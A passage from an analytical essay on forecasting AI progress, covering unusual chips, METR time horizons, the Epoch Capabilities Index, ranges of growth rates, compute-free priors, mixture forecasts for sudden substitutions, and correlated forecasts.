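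Models can be trained on unusual hardware. In 2023 Cerebras released language models it had trained on its wafers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Training that model took roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about 5,000 times less than a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A chip with one model built into it is of little use for training the next. But training and inference are less distinct than they were, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time generating attempts at problems. A chip that only generates answers quickly could do that part of the work.

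The size of the error in a forecast depends on the market share of unusual chips. Suppose these chips do five times as much useful work as their FLOP/s suggests. The table shows how much earlier a milestone would arrive if they supplied a given share of the FLOP/s the forecaster counted.

| Share of counted FLOP/s | True total relative to count | Earlier at 10.7-fold growth | Earlier at 3.6-fold growth |
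| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.2 | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3 months | 5–6 months |
| 50% | 3 | 5–6 months | 10 months |

Even the figure in the bottom row changes the date by less than a year. The true figure is probably nearer the top of the table, because GPUs and similar chips still dominate. The error would be larger only if unusual chips kept improving faster than GPUs for years, which would change the growth rate as well as the starting point.

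Optical and analog computers would be harder to measure. An analog chip can add numbers by combining electrical currents, but the result is noisy, so it has no exact number of bits to put into TPP. American export rules list optical computers by type, with no performance threshold. Neither technology has trained a leading AI model, and there is little reason yet to include either in a forecast.

Shafiq and Biewer want forecasters to model each type of chip separately, but they accept that GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028 and that extending GPU trends until then may not cause large errors. That period barely covers Kokotajlo's median date of mid-2028 for an automated coder. Lifland's date of mid-2030 falls in the period when Shafiq and Biewer expect the old trends to become less reliable.

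## How can forecasters protect themselves against a replaced metric?

Forecasters can protect themselves best by tracking what AI systems achieve alongside the compute that goes into them. If a new method changes how much systems achieve with a given amount of compute, the comparison will show it. For replacements that haven't happened yet, forecasters can only use wide ranges, forecasts that leave compute out, and an explicit allowance for surprise. Few of these methods have much of a track record in AI, and measures of what systems achieve can also fail.

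### Time horizons

The best-known output metric for AI agents is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

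$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as the horizon.

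A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. The 50% success rate also averages very uneven results. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

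GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week. At that rate, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for the latest models. The expanded suite it released in January (METR, 2026) already had relatively few tasks that they couldn't do, and in February METR called it nearly saturated. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might change the result to 8 or 20 hours. Longer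 tasks are expensive, because one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and work that requires judgement. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

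Errors in the human times have a limited effect on METR's time horizon trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data. In that reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the differences between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

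### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the cost of timing people by reusing benchmark results. Ho and colleagues, whose method for linking benchmarks it follows, assume that model $m$ scores

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$. $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores at once.

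The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, for example, would leave the fit to the data unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. It makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a forecaster can still extend a trend in points.

We can now roughly test such a forecast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the later scale. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives 166 for November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the actual record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, so progress was about one and a half times as fast as the trend. The test is rough because Epoch AI has added benchmarks and changed its statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology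 to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) justifies the new model by its better uncertainty estimates.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as data arrive, so a model's score can change even if it has no new results. Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 169. The difference equals nearly three months of progress at the old rate. The overall score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone forecasting when an automated coder will arrive should probably use the software engineering score.

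The ECI and time horizons agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 19-point lead over GPT-5 would be 3.8 doublings. That gives a horizon of 32 hours, which is not far from the reported work week.

### Could time horizon be the next clock speed?

Some forecasters suspect that time horizon, like clock speed, is a real property of the technology that tracks progress only for a while. Clock speed stalled as chipmakers turned to multiple cores. AI developers could get more done by running many agents at once or by making agents cheaper. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so its time-horizon metric would leave out much of that progress.

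The size of a gain is also hard to interpret. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more than all previous AI research. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, which is more believable.

Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not be an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 40, so progress between them may look faster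 than it was. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to linear, which makes the recent trend more trustworthy.

The ECI has a similar problem because it assumes an S-shaped curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but it would change the gaps between them. The index is therefore better evidence that one model beats another than that progress has sped up.

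A more practical worry is that neither metric predicts performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Naam estimates that the frontier time horizon at 80% success will be 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures would be about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts ECI scores into time horizons. Comparing the same models on both sides gives smaller ratios of 33 and 41.

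If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

Epoch AI tested six models more directly by giving them 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the standard for employees, even though the two in the title lead the ECI. Tests like this need human judges and cover few tasks, but they come closer to measuring work an employer would pay for.

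### Watching the conversion rate

Once forecasters have an output metric, they can track the conversion rate separately by subtracting compute growth from capability growth. They should also decide in advance how large a deviation would make them revise the forecast, because otherwise they may be tempted to treat every surprise as a one-off.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula offers one way to set the trigger. Suppose the conversion rate has tripled each year on average, with yearly changes typically deviating from that trend by 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the forecaster has data on five past changes. The formula gives a typical error of 0.31 orders of magnitude for the coming year. A trigger set at twice that error would go off if the conversion rate rose more than 12.5-fold or fell by more than 28%. Random variation alone would cause a false alarm about one year in 20.

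This trigger would catch a sudden tenfold gain on top of the usual tripling, roughly the gain Epoch AI thinks reasoning models brought. It would miss a lasting change from threefold to sixfold growth. A trigger half as wide might just catch that change in the first year, but would produce false alarms several times as often.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how a stated expectation helps. The arguments for very fast progress in 2025 had suggested a horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress was faster than before but without the expected jump.

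Noisy measurements can make a cautious trigger for revising a forecast too slow. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Steady progress towards 24 hours would have meant a horizon of six to seven hours by early February, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A trigger that required the expected value to fall outside METR's confidence interval would not have gone off. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), from March, still describes the forecast as much too conservative. A work-week horizon in November would be near the forecast's 80th percentile, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

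The clearest reported change of pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

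That would justify revising almost any forecast of capability. But a forecaster must first subtract the growth in Anthropic's compute to work out how much the conversion rate has changed. Secrecy about compute is the method's main weakness. Outsiders can't check that step properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Ranges instead of single values

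Marius Hobbhahn urged forecasters to replace the fixed growth rates in Bio Anchors with probability distributions. This can change a forecast substantially even if the average growth rate stays the same. Suppose a milestone requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which grows by one order of magnitude a year. The wait is six years, so the chance of reaching the milestone within five years is zero. If growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is either 12 years or four. The chance of reaching the milestone within five years rises to 50%, and the average wait rises to eight years.

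The model also has to account for growth rates that depend on each other. If physical compute and algorithmic progress each have a typical error of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, their combined error is 0.28 when the errors are unrelated and 0.4 when they always move together. Whitfill and colleagues argue that researchers need compute for experiments, which suggests some dependence. A simulation that draws the two rates independently will therefore give too narrow a range of dates.

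The best evidence about such ranges comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs missed by more than their formula predicted, so a forecaster should probably widen a calculated range. Nobody can run the same test on dates for transformative AI before it arrives. Hobbhahn's median of 2036 looks more plausible today than Bio Anchors' 2050, but that judgment relies on newer forecasts rather than an outcome.

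A range also accounts only for uncertainty in quantities already in the model. An engineer in 1860 could have put a very wide range on the steam pressure Watt assumed and still had no way to rate a jet engine.

### Counting each kind of chip separately

If AI hardware is becoming more varied, as Shafiq and Biewer argue, forecasters can project each type of chip and add up the useful work:

$$W = \sum_i N_i P_i u_i.$$

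$N_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, $P_i$ is their peak speed, and $u_i$ is the useful work they do per unit of peak speed.

A small category can become important if it grows quickly. Suppose GPUs supply 95% of useful work and grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Bogaart and colleagues report for new AI computing capacity. If another type of hardware starts at 5% but grows fivefold a year, it will supply 63% of the work after five years. The total will then be about 2.5 times what it would have been if all of it had grown at the GPU rate. That would bring a milestone forward by about five months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or nine months if it grows 3.6-fold.

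Epoch AI has built an Inference Performance Index because FLOP/s can greatly understate gains in inference performance. The index would be one source for $u_i$, but companies keep much of the other data private, and growth rates for new chips are based on very short histories. Nobody seems to have backtested a forecast of this kind, so the extra detail may add more error than it removes.

### Forecasts that leave compute out

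In 2021 Tom Davidson published a method called semi-informative priors. Its simplest version treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. If the first trial had a chance of 1 in 300, then after $n$ failed years the chance of success within the next $k$ years is

$$\frac{k}{300 + n + k - 1}.$$

After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next five is 5/374, or 1.3%. A starting chance of 1 in 100 gives 2.9% instead, and 1 in 1,000 gives 0.5%.

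These figures are low because the calculation ignores everything about the past 70 years except that AGI didn't arrive. 1.3% isn't a reasonable forecast for someone who knows that AI agents now finish week-long tasks, but it shows how much a higher number depends on recent trends. Davidson's central estimate was higher, at about 8% by 2036, partly because some versions of the method counted researchers' work or growth in compute as trials. Only the calendar version is therefore fully independent of compute.

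Surveys can capture reasons for doubt that no model includes. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the median was 2060. The 2023 date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. Researchers also know about the growth in compute, so their answers are only partly independent of it.

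A forecaster can also extend the trend in time horizons by date, without using compute. In a rough comparison using semiconductor data up to 2010, the calendar year predicted progress slightly better than cumulative investment did. This is weak evidence for extending the trend by date, which would probably fail if AI investment fell suddenly.

### A yearly chance of substitution

None of these methods allows directly for a new technology that makes the old trend irrelevant. A mixture forecast does this by giving such an event its own probability. Let $r$ be the yearly chance of a substitution and $s$ the share of substitutions large enough to close the remaining gap at once. The chance of at least one such event in $n$ years is

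$$q = 1 - (1 - rs)^n.$$

If a substitution has a 5% chance of happening each year, and half of substitutions are large enough, the chance $q$ of a large enough one within five years is $1 - 0.975^5$, or about 12%. A forecaster whose trend gives no chance of AI arriving in that period would add the full 12%. If the trend gives a chance $F$, the total is $1 - (1-F)(1-q)$, which is less than $F + q$ because in some cases AI would have arrived anyway.

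| Yearly chance of substitution | Chance of one that closes the gap within five years | Total if the trend alone gives 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 41% |
| 2% | 5% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 54% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% |

The result depends heavily on the 5% yearly chance of a gap-closing event, and history can't narrow that figure down much. Since 2012 AI has had at least two major substitutions, the transformer and reasoning models, but neither closed the gap to transformative AI. The chance of seeing no gap-closing event in 14 years would be 70% if the yearly chance were 2.5%, 49% if it were 5%, and 23% if it were 10%. Base rates from other technologies are also too imprecise to show which yearly chance is right.

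The share $s$ should rise as AI gets closer to the milestone, because a hundredfold improvement in efficiency can close a gap of two orders of magnitude but not one of six. Using 50% for every year probably overstates the chance of an early surprise and understates the chance of a later one.

A substitution can also delay the milestone. Developers normally have no reason to adopt a worse method, so a delay requires the old method to stall and its replacement to depend on something slow. The switch to multiple cores, for example, depended on programmers rewriting their software. AI developers might similarly need years to collect data or build practice environments for a new kind of system.

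The trend with a 40% chance of arrival within five years, spread evenly over the period, might also have a 2.5% chance each year of a stall that stops it from delivering in time. With substitutions at 5% a year, this stall risk lowers the total chance of arrival from 47% to 45%. If the yearly chance of a stall is about 9%, the total is back at 40%, the same as in a forecast that allows for no surprises. Forecasters who include only the helpful surprises will tend to predict dates that are too early.

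Nobody appears to have backtested a mixture forecast of this kind for AI. AI Impacts' data on technological jumps could support a test in other fields, but the researchers looked for dramatic cases, so an estimate of $r$ from their data would be too high.

### Do agreeing forecasts count as separate evidence?

Models that share a projection of compute also share its errors. If $n$ forecasts have errors of the same size, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

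$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth only 1.15 independent ones. Crox's update of Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both give dates around 2030 or earlier, but both assume rapid growth in effective compute, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to.

A forecaster can test whether AI timeline models depend on the same assumption about compute growth by halving that growth in each model. If every forecast date moves later by a similar amount, the models agreed mainly because they shared that assumption. Comparing them is still useful for questions they treat differently, such as how much AI could speed up research without more compute.

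Output metrics can share errors too. The ECI and time horizons both showed faster progress from 2024, when reasoning models arrived. For models at that level, both metrics rely more on hard coding and reasoning tests. These may separate models more sharply than the older, easier tests did, so part of the acceleration could come from the tests. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own office work has less in common with either metric, and its results gave less support to early dates.
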